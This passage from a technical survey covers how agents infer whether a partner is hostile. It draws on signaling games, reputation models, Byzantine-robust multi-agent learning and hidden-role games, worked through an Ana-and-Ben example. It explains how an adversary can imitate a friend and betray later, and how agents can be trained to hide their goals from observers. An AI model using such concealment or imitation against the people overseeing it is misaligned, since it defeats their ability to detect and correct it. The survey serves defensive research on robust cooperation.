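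This gives Ana another innocent explanation for why Ben stays, which is that he may have no interest in this client. Taylor-Davies and colleagues study agents whose reward weights are all zero. Partners can have different aims, but none gains from another's failure.

### Which methods assume goodwill

| Method | What it infers about the partner | Needs to see its actions | Can the partner be hostile? |
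|---|---|---|---|
| HBA | Rule of behaviour | Yes | Yes, if the set includes such a type |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Preferences and behaviour | Yes | No |
| I-POMDP | Reward function, abilities and beliefs | No | Yes |
| Social MDP | Physical and social goals | Yes | Yes |
| BAPOSGMCP | Rule of behaviour | No | Yes, if the set includes such a policy |
| ATPO, RecBayes | Team and task | No | No |
| GRILL | Goals | Sees the full state | No, only uninterested |

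Most of the methods that scale best when a partner's actions are hidden either assume its goodwill or have not been tested with partners whose goodwill was in doubt. Zhu and Lin tested planners against both rational and malicious opponents in a routing game with up to 50 agents, but every move was visible. Most of these methods also treat the partner's behaviour as a sign of its type and don't allow for the partner acting to mislead an observer.

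Leaving enemies out of the set of possible types can lead to bad decisions. Suppose Ana believes that Ben either always joins or joins three weeks in five, but he never joins. As reports of Stay come in, she becomes confident that he is the less reliable friend. Joining such a friend is worth 2.4 on average, so she joins every week and, because the payoffs are delayed, does not notice that she is earning nothing. More reports only strengthen her mistaken belief. She can detect the mistake by checking how well her best explanation fits the reports. About eight in ten will be Stay, and a friend who joins three weeks in five would produce that many only about 2 percent of the time.

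## How an adversary can pass for a friend

So far Ana has assumed that a friendly Ben joins and a hostile Ben stays, whether or not anyone is watching. But if a hostile Ben knows that she will use this week's report to decide what to do next week, he has a reason to join. His choice now depends on what she will conclude from it, and her conclusion should depend on what an enemy in his position would do. Bayes' rule still holds, but Ana has to work out the probability that each type joins from that type's incentives instead of treating it as fixed.

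### Pooling and separating

Economists study this problem with *signaling games*. A sender knows its own type and chooses a signal, which may be a message or an action. A receiver sees the signal and then chooses an action. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines two extreme outcomes. In a *separating equilibrium*, each type sends a different signal, so the receiver learns the type. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing. An equilibrium can also be partly revealing, for instance if a hostile type copies the friendly one only some of the time.

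If Ben would join whether he was friendly or hostile, seeing him join should not change Ana's belief about him. She would be misled only if she thought that enemies always stay, because she would then become certain that he was a friend. Eilat and Neeman (2023) suggest that deception can be judged only against what the receiver expects in equilibrium. They also repeat Sobel's point that deception need not involve lying. A hostile Ben who does a good week's work, for example, has told Ana nothing false.

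A signal separates friends from enemies when an enemy would lose more by copying it than he could gain from being trusted. Suppose Ben can do Ana a favour that lowers his own reward by 1 and raises hers by 3. A friend who puts a weight of 0.5 on her reward gains 0.5 overall by doing it, while an enemy who puts a weight of −1 on it loses 4. The favour therefore proves Ben's goodwill unless her trust is worth more than 4 to an enemy. The *single-crossing condition* is the general requirement that a strong signal be less burdensome for the types it is meant to identify. In the classic example, education can signal ability to an employer because more able workers find it easier to acquire.

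### Sobel's adviser

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied an agent who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain, such as an adviser who is either a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. Because only actions can show reliability, an adviser gains by building a reputation for accurate and valuable information. The theory also describes when the adviser does better to exploit that reputation.

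A small example shows the trade-off. Ana writes one proposal a week for two weeks. Each week the client is equally likely to want a short proposal or a long one, and only Ana's adviser knows which. She gains 1 if she writes the right one in the first week and loses 1 if she writes the wrong one. In the second week, she gains or loses k. The adviser is either a friend, who gains whatever she gains, or an enemy, who gains whatever she loses. Ana thinks the adviser is more likely to be a friend, so she starts by following the advice.

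An enemy who lies in the first week gains 1. Ana then knows he is an enemy and ignores him, so he gains nothing on average in the second week. If he tells the truth first, he loses 1, but he can lie in the second week and gain k. He therefore tells the truth first if k − 1 is more than 1, which means k is above 2. His first-week advice is then worth exactly as much to Ana as a friend's.

This adviser always knows the truth, so a single false statement exposes him. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to people whose private information is noisy. The public then has trouble telling an honest error from a lie, and opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone fully finding them out. A false statement may also come from incompetence, so *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model of people delegating to AI, gives the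 sender's type two dimensions, honesty and ability.

A good reputation can even make lying more likely. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) models a sender, such as a health agency, that wants the public to take precautions even when the risk is low. The agency can imitate a type that is mostly honest but sometimes exaggerates the risk. In the equilibrium that is best for the agency, it usually tells the truth less often as its reputation rises. Once its reputation is very high, it exaggerates every time the risk is low, and the public still follows its advice. One exaggeration doesn't expose the agency, because the mostly honest type exaggerates too.

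### Two weeks with a hostile partner

Now suppose Ana and Ben play Join or Stay for two weeks, and the second week's payoffs are k times as large. A friendly Ben joins in both weeks. A hostile Ben, who puts a weight of −1 on Ana's payoff, gets 4 − 4 = 0 if both join, 2 − 0 = 2 if he stays while she joins, and 0 if both stay. He would never join if they played for only one week, so he joins in the first week only if it helps him in the second.

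Assume first that Ana sees his actions exactly and starts with a probability p above one half that he is friendly. If he stays in the first week, she knows he is hostile, so she stays in the second.

| When a hostile Ben betrays Ana | His objective over two weeks | Her reward over two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2k = 2k |
| Second week | 0 + 2k = 2k | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Both weeks | 2 + 2k | 0 |

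With exact observation, the adversary cannot betray Ana twice. If k is below 1, he betrays her immediately and the types separate. If k is above 1, he waits and the types pool in the first week. Ana learns nothing from his good behaviour, but she still joins in the second week because p is above one half.

His waiting sometimes helps her. She ends up with 4 if an enemy betrays her in the second week and 2k if he betrays her in the first. If k is between 1 and 2, both do better when he hides his motives than when he shows them immediately. If k is above 2, she would rather find out early.

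If p is below one half, the equilibrium can be partly revealing. With p = 0.4 and k = 2, Ana would stay if there were only one week. Over two weeks, a hostile Ben joins in the first week with probability two-thirds. The total chance that Ben joins is 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, so joining is worth 3.2 to Ana that week. If she sees him join, her probability that he is friendly rises to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and she joins in the second week half the time. This makes a hostile Ben indifferent between a certain 2 now and an even chance of 4 later. The second week gives him a reason to join in the first, which lets Ana work with a partner she would otherwise avoid.

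### How noise protects a traitor

Now suppose Ana relies on the colleague's weekly report, which has an accuracy of 0.8. When p is above 0.8, she still joins after one report of Stay, because the report could be a mistake about a friend. A hostile Ben therefore gains nothing by behaving well in the first week, since she would overlook a true report of Stay too. Whatever k is, he betrays her in both weeks and gets 2 + 2k. With k = 3, he gets 8, compared with 6 when she sees his actions exactly.

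If p is between 0.5 and 0.8, a bad report can change her mind. Suppose she expects enemies to stay in the first week, so she joins in the second only after a report of Join. A hostile Ben who betrays her immediately gets 2, plus a 20 percent chance of another 2k because the report may be wrong. If he joins first, he has only an 80 percent chance of 2k. He prefers to join first if

0.8 × 2k > 2 + 0.2 × 2k, that is, k > 1.67

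With exact observation, k only had to be above 1. The noise makes good behaviour less worthwhile for the adversary, since a false report may ruin his reputation anyway.

But complete pooling cannot be an equilibrium here. If Ana were sure that even an enemy would join in the first week, she would dismiss any report of Stay as an error, and an enemy could then safely stay. A hostile Ben therefore has to randomise when k is above 1.67. With p = 0.7 and k = 2, he joins in the first week 56 percent of the time, and Ana stays after a report of Stay 83 percent of the time. She has to punish some friends for false reports, because otherwise enemies would have no reason to join in the first week.

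### When a small doubt sustains cooperation

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) found in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that hidden motives can also keep two selfish players cooperating. In their game, each player gets 0 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. A lone defector gets a, which is more than 1, and a lone cooperator gets b, which is less than 0. If both players know that both are selfish and how many rounds there will be, they defect in every round. Both will defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. In experiments, however, people often cooperate for some time.

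Suppose Ana believes there is a small probability δ that Ben can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying her previous move. Otherwise he is selfish. Kreps and colleagues show that a selfish Ben will imitate tit-for-tat for most of a long game:

1. If he defects after she has cooperated, she knows that he is selfish, and both defect from then on. He gets at most a from that round and nothing afterwards.
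2. Ana can cooperate until he defects and then defect for the rest of the game. If she has just cooperated and n rounds remain, this earns her at least δn + b on average.
3. By playing tit-for-tat, a selfish Ben earns at most a − b less than she does. His expected reward from continuing therefore also grows with n.
4. When more than (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ rounds remain, continuing is worth more than a, so he cooperates as long as she does.

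Until then, a selfish Ben and a tit-for-tat Ben act alike, and Ana's belief stays at δ. The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length. In equilibria that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other, nobody defects while more than 1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ rounds remain.

On this scale, the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has a = 2 and b = −0.5. If δ is 0.1, the limit is 63 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds both players cooperate for at least the first 937. If δ is 0.01, the limit is 603. Kreps and colleagues point out that the limits are loose. For example, with a = 1.5, b = −1 and a partner who certainly plays tit-for-tat, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, but it should occur only in the last one. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely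 Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

Even if Ana knows that Ben is selfish, he still plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, as long as he isn't sure that she knows. She pretends to believe him because she gains from the cooperation too. As in the email game, uncertainty several levels up in what they know about each other's knowledge can change what both of them do.

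However, the effect of doubt depends on what the doubt is about. Tit-for-tat is a behaviour type that no fixed set of payoffs for each round would produce. Kreps and colleagues also consider doubt about payoffs, where a player may enjoy cooperating with a partner who cooperates. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both defect in every round. The player known to be selfish will defect in the last round, so even a partner who enjoys mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate then, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in each earlier round. If both players' payoffs are in doubt, long cooperation is possible, but there are also equilibria without it. A small chance that Ben has a kinder reward weight therefore supports cooperation less than a small chance that he plays tit-for-tat.

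### Why hiding helps in one case and hurts in the other

The selfish player in the dilemma and the enemy in Sobel's model both imitate someone more trustworthy, but they differ in what they earn while doing it. The selfish player earns 1 in every round of mutual cooperation and would earn 0 once exposed, so he wants the pretence to last. In a long game, his partner loses little from his eventual defection compared with what they have both gained.

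An enemy with a weight of −1 gets 0 from a week of mutual joining, no more than if both stayed. He gains only by betraying his partner, so he waits only if a later betrayal would gain him more. A longer relationship is enough to keep a selfish player cooperating, but an enemy also needs higher stakes later.

Ana may still profit if an enemy waits before harming her. Suppose n ordinary weeks come before a final week with payoffs k times as large, and a hostile Ben waits until that final week to harm her. In each ordinary week she gets 2 more than she would by staying, and in the final week she loses 2k, so she comes out ahead if n is greater than k. If the final week is worth ten ordinary ones, she needs more than ten ordinary weeks before it.

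### Training an agent to hide its aim

A learning agent can acquire this kind of concealment without any model of the observer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent that knew which of two goals would pay. A second agent would later have to infer the goal by watching it. They trained the first agent alone, to maximise

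J = E[r] + β I(A; G | S)

The last term is the *mutual information* between the agent's action A and the goal G, given the state S. It measures how much an observer who sees the state could learn about the goal from the action. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative β for hiding it. In practice, the method compares the agent's policy for the current goal with its average policy over all goals, and penalises any difference when β is negative.

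The same measure applies to Ben's type. If he is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, his action reveals one bit when the types separate and none when they pool, in which case no observer can do better than its prior. Otherwise, the measure is only an upper limit on what an observer learns, since the observer may not work out what the action means.

In the first experiment, the goals were the two upper corners of a five-by-five grid. Agents that had learned to share their goal turned left or right immediately, while agents that had learned to hide it went straight up for as long as they could without lengthening their route. Observers took about 30 percent longer to reach the goal when the first agent hid it. Agents trained without the extra term fell in between, but closer to those that shared, so an agent that merely pursues its own reward may reveal a good deal about its goal.

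Hiding did not reduce the agent's reward there, because several routes were equally short. In a second game, each door had its own key, and a master key on a longer route opened both. In about half of the training runs, agents trained to hide learned to take the master key, giving up some reward to delay revealing which door they wanted. Observers trained with these agents reached the door first or tied much less than half the time, compared with about 100 percent when the first agent took the short route.

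Strouse and colleagues also tried using the states the agent visits in place of its actions, with I(S; G). This suits an observer that sees where its partner ends up but not what it does. The choice makes little difference in a grid where the result of each move is certain, but it matters under partial observability, because hiding actions is of little use if the observer can infer the goal from the resulting states. Both versions require the agent to know during training whether the observer will be a friend or an enemy.

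### Partners who behave well only at low stakes

An online seller can earn good ratings on cheap items, then take payment for several expensive ones and disappear. *Responding to Sneaky Agents in Multi-agent Domains* (Seymour and Peterson, 2009) adapts the I-POMDP to partners like this. Each agent has a trust level that affects its rewards and can change over time, and its partner must also estimate that level. When the agent does something unexpected, the partner compares how well a model of a trustworthy agent and a model of an untrustworthy one would have predicted the resulting observation, then adjusts its estimate.

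The method was tested in a cooperative version of the two-door tiger game, in which the agents must open the safe door together to get a reward. Each success doubles the next reward, but an agent can instead open the tiger door while its partner tries the safe door, which doubles its own reward and penalises the partner. The trust level is the number of successes after which an agent betrays its partner. The table shows average rewards relative to the best method. The trust-vector method keeps a fading record of the partner's past behaviour.

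| Method | Cooperated | Betrayed | Paid to restore trust | Reset the reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP with trust levels | 79.5% | 7.4% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary I-POMDP | 70.0% | 14.6% | 15.4% | 0% | 0.57 |
| Trust vector | 73.1% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 21.4% | 0.86 |

The trust-vector agents suffered the fewest betrayals but earned less than the agents with trust levels, because they became suspicious and kept returning the reward to its starting value. The agents with trust levels learned how far they could trust a partner. After a betrayal, they cooperated until the reward reached the value at which the partner had betrayed them, then reset the game.

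This worked less well when the partner's level fell unnoticed. Suppose an agent whose level has dropped to three betrays its partner in the sixth game. The partner concludes that the danger begins at the sixth game, so the agent can betray it again in the third. Detection was also easier than it would be for Ana, because a betrayed agent could tell from its penalty that its partner had lied. Seymour and Peterson leave noisier environments to future work.

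The partners in these tests also betrayed at thresholds that changed at random, whereas a strategic enemy would choose when to betray. In the two-week game with exact observation, he waits whenever the next stakes are higher, so doubling the reward after every success gives him a reason to keep waiting. Ana could make him reveal himself earlier by keeping the second week's stakes below the first week's, but she would then gain less with a friend.

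### Defining attitude by reaction

An enemy's actions may look exactly like a friend's, but the way he responds to Ana's plans could still give him away. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, define an environment's attitude by how it reacts to the agent's private strategy. Their "environment" can be another agent. It starts from a default strategy and can move away from it at a cost. If Q(z) is the default probability of action z and U(z) is the agent's expected payoff when the environment chooses z, then its response is

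P(z) ∝ Q(z) exp(βU(z))

This β measures the environment's attitude and is unrelated to the β in the training objective above. A positive value describes a friendly environment, which shifts towards actions that help the agent, and a negative value describes an adversarial one. If the value is near zero, the environment hardly reacts. The agent has a similar parameter for how freely it can change its own strategy. In equilibrium, the agent and the environment respond to each other.

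Their first example is a machine with two arms, exactly one of which pays 1 in each round. By default it puts the prize behind the first arm 40 percent of the time and behind the second 60 percent. One player chooses by fair coin flips, while another pulls the first arm for 500 rounds and then the second for 500. The formula gives the following average rewards:

| Machine | β | Random player | Predictable player |
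|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The random player earns the same from every machine, so it cannot tell from its rewards which are hostile. The predictable player can tell them apart, but an adversary can exploit it. Once the agent knows a machine's attitude, it should be predictable with a friend and randomise against an enemy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses the same idea in a test with three rooms, each requiring a different strategy. The agent has to randomise in the room with the enemy.

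Friendly environments can also change which option is best. In another of Ortega and Legg's experiments, four arms had different average payoffs, and those with higher averages varied less. The agent should mostly choose the arm with the highest average if the machine is indifferent, but switch to a more variable arm if the machine is friendly enough, because the machine can more easily shift that arm's payoffs in the agent's favour.

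Ortega and Legg suggest a test for whether an environment reacts at all. The agent can measure whether the environment's choices still depend on the agent's strategy after accounting for the action it took. If they do, the environment must have some information about the agent's private plans.

Such a reaction differs from a reward weight. A selfish Ben joins if he thinks Ana is likely to join, which benefits her, so he reacts as a friend would. In a single week, a Ben with a weight of −1 stays whatever he expects her to do, so by this test he is indifferent. The definitions give different results because the environment in Ortega and Legg's model has no reward of its own, while Ben's choice depends on his reward as well as hers.

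The model also covers only one round. Ortega and Legg note that inferring an attitude from past interactions requires further assumptions, such as that the attitude stays the same over time. Even an enemy whose motives never change can violate this assumption in practice, because he may respond helpfully to Ana's plans while the stakes are low.

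## What counts as a good policy when a teammate may be hostile

If an enemy can pass for a friend, Ana will sometimes have to act without knowing which Ben is. She could guard against the worst case and treat him as hostile whatever she has seen. Or she could do what is best on average, under either her prior or her current belief. Either average depends on how a hostile Ben would behave, and the cautious assumption is that he does as much harm as he can.

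Suppose Ben is friendly with probability 0.7, and Ana gets one report of his last action. The report is correct with probability 0.8. As before, a friend always joins, and we assume for now that an enemy always stays. The table shows Ana's average payoff this week.

| Standard | What Ana does | With a friend | With an enemy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Always stays | 2 | 2 | 2 |
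| Prior | Always joins | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Current belief | Joins after a report of Join | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Always staying protects Ana from enemies, but it earns her only half of what she could earn with a friend. In a team of ten, the same standard would make her treat all nine colleagues as saboteurs. If she uses the report, she avoids most of the harm from enemies but loses a little with friends, because some reports about them are false.

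### Minimising regret

The worst-case standard doesn't account for how rare enemies are, while the averages depend on a prior that may be wrong. *Minimax regret* needs no prior and is less pessimistic than the worst-case standard. Ana's regret is the difference between what she earns and what she would have earned if she had known Ben's type. If she always stays, her regret is 2 with a friend, and if she always joins, it is 2 with an enemy. If she follows the report, it is 0.4 with either, and no other rule has a lower maximum. However, she earns less on average by following the report than by always joining when enemies are rare, for example 3.4 instead of 3.6 if 90 percent of partners are friendly.

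In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (2026) look for a compromise in capture-the-flag games where one team does not know where its opponents have hidden their flag. The hidden type is the flag's location rather than a teammate's loyalty, but the difficulty is similar because opponents who know the team's prior can exploit it. For example, the team may expect its opponents to use three hiding places 60, 10 and 30 percent of the time, when they actually use them 0, 5 and 95 percent of the time.

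Their standard keeps only part of the prior. It assumes that any group of types with a total prior probability at or below a small threshold δ will stay at or below δ. The probabilities can otherwise change in any way, and the team minimises its worst expected regret across all allowed probabilities. With δ = 0.1 and a prior of 10 percent for enemies, Ana should join regardless of the report, since her expected regret is then at most 0.2. With a prior of 11 percent, enemies no longer count as rare, any mixture of friends and enemies is possible, and she should follow the report. The choice of δ therefore matters a great deal when there are few types.

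*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) instead trains an agent against the worst-case prior over a set of training partners. For any policy, that prior puts all its weight on the partners with which the policy does worst. This protects the agent from a bad mixture of training partners, but not from a kind of enemy missing from the set.

### A team in which any member may be hostile

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) formally defines both the standard based on the prior and the one based on the current belief for teams acting over many steps. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that has failed or fallen under an attacker's control but still appears to work. The paper's model, the *Bayesian Adversarial Robust Dec-POMDP*, is a Dec-POMDP with two additions.

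The first addition is a *type vector*, θ = (θ¹, …, θᴺ), which chance draws at the start of each episode. Agent i is loyal if θⁱ = 0 and adversarial if θⁱ = 1. The other addition is *action replacement*. Every agent i chooses an action aⁱ using its own policy, but if it is adversarial, an action âⁱ from the adversary's policy takes the place of aⁱ:

āⁱ = aⁱ if θⁱ = 0, and āⁱ = âⁱ if θⁱ = 1

The next state and the shared reward depend on the resulting joint action, ā. The adversary knows the type vector and tries to minimize the team's total reward.

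These two types cover many attitudes. If two agents share a reward r, an agent that puts weight a on its partner's reward has the linked reward (1 + a)r, so it wants r to be high if a is above −1 and low if a is below −1. Whether Ben is selfish or fond of Ana matters only when their rewards differ, as in Join or Stay.

Let V_θ(s) be the team's expected discounted reward from state s when the types are θ. If π is the loyal agents' policy and π̂ the adversary's, the standards are:

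- *Worst case*: choose π to maximise min V_θ(s), with every θⁱ set to 1.
- *Ex ante robustness*: choose π to maximise the average of min V_θ(s) under the prior p(θ).
- *Ex interim robustness*: choose π to maximise the average of min V_θ(s) under the current belief p(θ | H), where H is the agent's history.

In each case, the minimum is over the adversary's policies π̂. Because the minimum is inside the average, the adversary chooses the most damaging policy for each type vector separately, while the loyal agents must choose without knowing the true vector. A pair of policies (π, π̂) that solves the ex ante or ex interim problem is an equilibrium of that kind. Li and colleagues prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist in finite games, though the loyal agents may have to randomise.

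The ex ante agent in Li and colleagues' work returns to its prior after every history. In game theory, "ex ante" more often describes a player who picks a complete plan before the game starts, and such a plan can include "stay after a report of Stay". If Ana chose the best complete plan in the example above, she would average 3.0, the same as when she follows her current belief. Li and colleagues are therefore comparing agents that use evidence about teammates with agents that ignore it.

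### Learning an ex interim policy

To find the ex interim equilibrium, Li and colleagues extend the equation behind HBA, the planning method that weights a partner's possible types by their probabilities. Their *robust Harsanyi-Bellman equation* gives the value of joint action ā in state s to an agent with belief b:

Q(s, ā, b) = max min { R(s, ā) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, ā) p(θ | H′) π̄(ā′ | H′, b′, θ) Q(s′, ā′, b′) }

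The sum is over next states s′, type vectors θ and next joint actions ā′. The maximum is over the loyal agents' policies, and the minimum is over the adversary's. The policy π̄ uses the loyal policy for agents of type 0 and the adversary's for agents of type 1. The agent adds this step's reward to the discounted value of the next step, weighting each type vector by the belief the agent will hold by then. HBA has no minimum because it takes each type's behaviour as given. If there are finitely many states, actions and beliefs, applying the equation repeatedly converges to a single solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

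To update its belief about the other agents' types by Bayes' rule, an agent would need their policies, which it does not have after training. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network with a memory to estimate the types from the agent's history. During training they know who the adversary is, so they can penalise the network more when it gives the true types less probability.

Li and colleagues train the policies on two timescales. The adversary learns quickly, so it stays close to the most damaging attack on the team's current policy, while the loyal agents learn slowly. They prove that this converges to an ex interim equilibrium with probability one, assuming that a globally stable equilibrium exists. In practice, a much higher learning rate for the adversary could make training unstable, so they instead updated the adversary ten times for each update of the loyal agents in the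 simplest test game and five times in the other two. Half of the training episodes had no adversary, and in the rest each agent was equally likely to be the adversary.

### Tests in three games

The resulting method, EIR-MAPPO, builds on the MAPPO algorithm. Li and colleagues tested it in three games:

- In a *matrix game*, two agents play 100 rounds. In one state they score by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones.
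- In *Level-Based Foraging*, four agents on a 12-by-12 grid have to work together to collect food.
- In *StarCraft II*, four marines fight three enemy marines. One of the four may be a traitor, though it cannot shoot its own side.

The experiments compared the new method with two ordinary methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, and three robust ones. M3DDPG prepares each agent for harmful actions by all the others, RMAAC prepares agents for corrupted observations, and EAR-MAPPO is the ex ante version of the new method, without the belief network. Another version of the new method received the teammates' true types, to show how much an agent could gain from knowing them perfectly.

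Li and colleagues trained five teams with each method, using different random seeds. They then froze each team and trained a new adversary to control each member in turn, for 10 attacks in the matrix game and 20 in each of the others. They also tried teammates that acted at random, teammates with distorted observations, and adversaries trained against a different algorithm.

Against the adversaries trained to attack it, EIR-MAPPO scored close to the maximum under attack in all three games and did as well as the version that was given the types. It also cooperated about as well as MAPPO when nobody was hostile. In the matrix game, the maximum under attack is 50 out of 100, because an agent facing a traitor can do no better than choose at random, which scores half the time whatever the traitor does.

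Averaged over all attack types, EIR-MAPPO earned 5.81 percent more reward than the baselines in the matrix game, 5.88 percent more in foraging and 25.45 percent more in StarCraft. The larger gain in StarCraft may have come from how the marines responded to the traitor. In one match, the traitor moved forward and two EAR-MAPPO marines retreated as if a teammate were coming to cover them, leaving a badly wounded marine to die alone. EIR-MAPPO's marines kept focusing their fire on one enemy at a time, and healthy marines shielded wounded ones.

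Some of this gain may come from memory rather than from beliefs about loyalty. In the published settings, the policy networks have no memory and the belief network does, so removing the belief also removes the agent's only record of the past. An ex ante agent with memory would be a fairer comparison.

The tests also had at most one adversary per episode, and no agent changed sides during play. Li and colleagues regard several adversaries, or adversaries that attack only occasionally, as straightforward extensions. The method's reliance on knowing agents' true types during training has no such easy fix. A company that knew which of its past employees had been saboteurs could train a belief network on their records, but the network would learn only how those saboteurs behaved.

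### When the adversary imitates a friend

Li and colleagues offer a proof that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one for every type. They argue that the agent's belief converges to the true type, and that an agent that knows the true type cannot do worse than one that does not. For convergence, they assume finitely many types, each with a positive prior probability. But convergence also requires the types to produce different observations, which they do not do under pooling.

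Suppose Ben is hostile, but joined last week to earn a good report and stays this week. If Ana still believes that enemies always stay, she joins after a report of Join. She averages only 0.4 with an enemy, because she trusts him 80 percent of the time. Her overall average falls from 3.0 to 2.64, less than the 2.8 she would get by ignoring the report. If she knew that enemies imitate friends, she would ignore the report and join, as she would under her prior, so the correct belief would give her no advantage over the prior here.

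More evidence can make an agent more wrong if it ignores the possibility that a hostile teammate is imitating a friendly one. Suppose Ana starts with a 40 percent chance that Ben is friendly, and he works on the bid for ten weeks. If eight of the ten reports she receives correctly say that he worked, and she ignores the possibility of imitation, her belief that he is friendly rises above 99.9 percent. When he then betrays her, she gets 0, while an agent that had kept to its prior would have stayed and earned 2.

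A hostile teammate that always acts like a friendly one does no harm, but the long-run guarantee does not cover a single seriously harmful betrayal before the agent identifies the teammate as hostile. If the harm does not affect its observations, the agent's belief about the teammate may never converge.

Li and colleagues trained the adversaries against teams that had already finished training, so the adversaries could have learned to behave well at first and betray the team later. But the matrix game gives them little reason to wait. A round of good behaviour gives the team half a point more than it would get from choosing at random, and a successful betrayal takes away half a point. Waiting therefore helps the adversary only if one good round makes more than one betrayal possible. A game with rising stakes would be a harder test.

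*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) builds on this line of work without assuming a prior over types. In its model, a central planner announces an action for every agent, and a hidden group of traitors can replace their own actions after seeing the plan. The planner sees the states and rewards, but not who the traitors are or what they did. The planner's *security regret* is the sum, over K episodes, of the gap between the best return any policy can guarantee and the return its own policy guarantees.

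They prove that no learning method can keep this regret low against every possible traitor. For example, suppose Ana chooses between two plans every week. One gives her 1 point whatever Ben does, and the other gives her 1 point only if he does his part, but she does not know which is which. If Ben always does his part, both plans always give her the point, so she cannot tell them apart. Whatever method she uses to choose, under at least one of the two possible labelings she picks the vulnerable plan at least half the time on average. Her security regret over K weeks is then at least K/2, even though she has never lost a point.

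Sun and Wang also give a method whose expected security regret is at most

Õ(H²S√(AK)) + E[D]

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions, and the symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. D measures how much less harm the traitors did than they could have done. If they always attack as hard as they can, D is zero and the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The planner can therefore learn to withstand a traitor that attacks with full force, while one that holds back can leave it vulnerable indefinitely. The method never tries to identify the traitors. It does require solving a difficult optimisation problem in each episode, for which Sun and Wang give no efficient algorithm.

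These results concern a central planner that sees the full state, so they do not directly refute the proof by Li and colleagues. But they show that a long record of good outcomes does not establish that a team is safe.

### From known teams to hidden roles

In a different approach, the team chooses a complete plan and assumes that its enemies know it. This is usual in *adversarial team games*, where two teams have opposite goals and everyone knows who is on which team. A *team maxmin equilibrium* is the joint policy that gives a team the highest payoff against opponents who respond to it as well as they can. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) describes it as the best Nash equilibrium for the team and notes that other Nash equilibria can be much worse.

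Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, extend the idea to games such as Mafia and Avalon, in which chance secretly assigns players to two teams. The traitors know everyone's role. The loyal players, usually a majority, do not. Carminati and colleagues explain why the usual solution concepts fail here:

- A *Nash equilibrium* can leave a whole team stuck in a bad outcome, as mutual staying does in Join or Stay.
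- A *team-correlated equilibrium* lets teammates agree on a secret plan before the game. In a hidden-role game, chance has not yet picked the teams at that point, so nobody knows whom to share the secret with.

A *hidden-role equilibrium* is a team maxmin equilibrium of a modified game that splits each player into a loyal version and a treacherous one. The loyal versions form one team and the treacherous versions form the other, which makes this an ordinary team game. Both versions of a player share a name, so the other players can see what that player did but not which version did it. Between moves, the players can exchange as many rounds of messages as the loyal team finds useful.

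The loyal team has to commit to its plan first. If the traitors committed first, the loyal players could choose a long password the traitors had not planned for, announce it together in the opening round, and expose everyone who did not say it.

A hidden-role equilibrium uses the prior over roles, but it is defined by comparing complete plans, which cover how loyal players respond to anything they could learn during the game. Since the traitors know the plan, they can imitate a loyal player whenever that helps them, so the plan's value already accounts for the kind of deception that makes naive beliefs about roles unreliable.

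### What private messages make possible

Carminati and colleagues illustrate the effect of communication with a version of matching pennies. One of n players is secretly a traitor, and everyone picks 0 or 1 at the same time. The loyal players win if all n choices match, including the traitor's. The table shows how often they win with the best plan.

| Players | No messages or public messages | Private messages | Known roles and a secret agreement |
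|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/32 | 1/7 | 1/2 |

Public messages are useless in this game because the traitor hears them too. Whatever the others say, the traitor can work out whether they are more likely to match on 0 or on 1 and pick the opposite.

To see how private messages help, suppose there are four players and a trusted mediator who tells each of them privately what to choose. The mediator picks at random from the ten lists of instructions in which at most one player's number differs from the others'. Suppose the traitor's instruction is 0. Five lists fit this:

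1. All four players have 0.
2. The traitor has 0 and the other three have 1.
3. The traitor and two others have 0, and the remaining player has 1. This can happen in three ways.

In the last three lists, the loyal players disagree and lose. They win with the first list if the traitor plays 0 and with the second if it plays 1, so either way they win one time in five. The mediator usually gives somebody the wrong number so that the traitor cannot tell whether disobeying will help or hurt the team.

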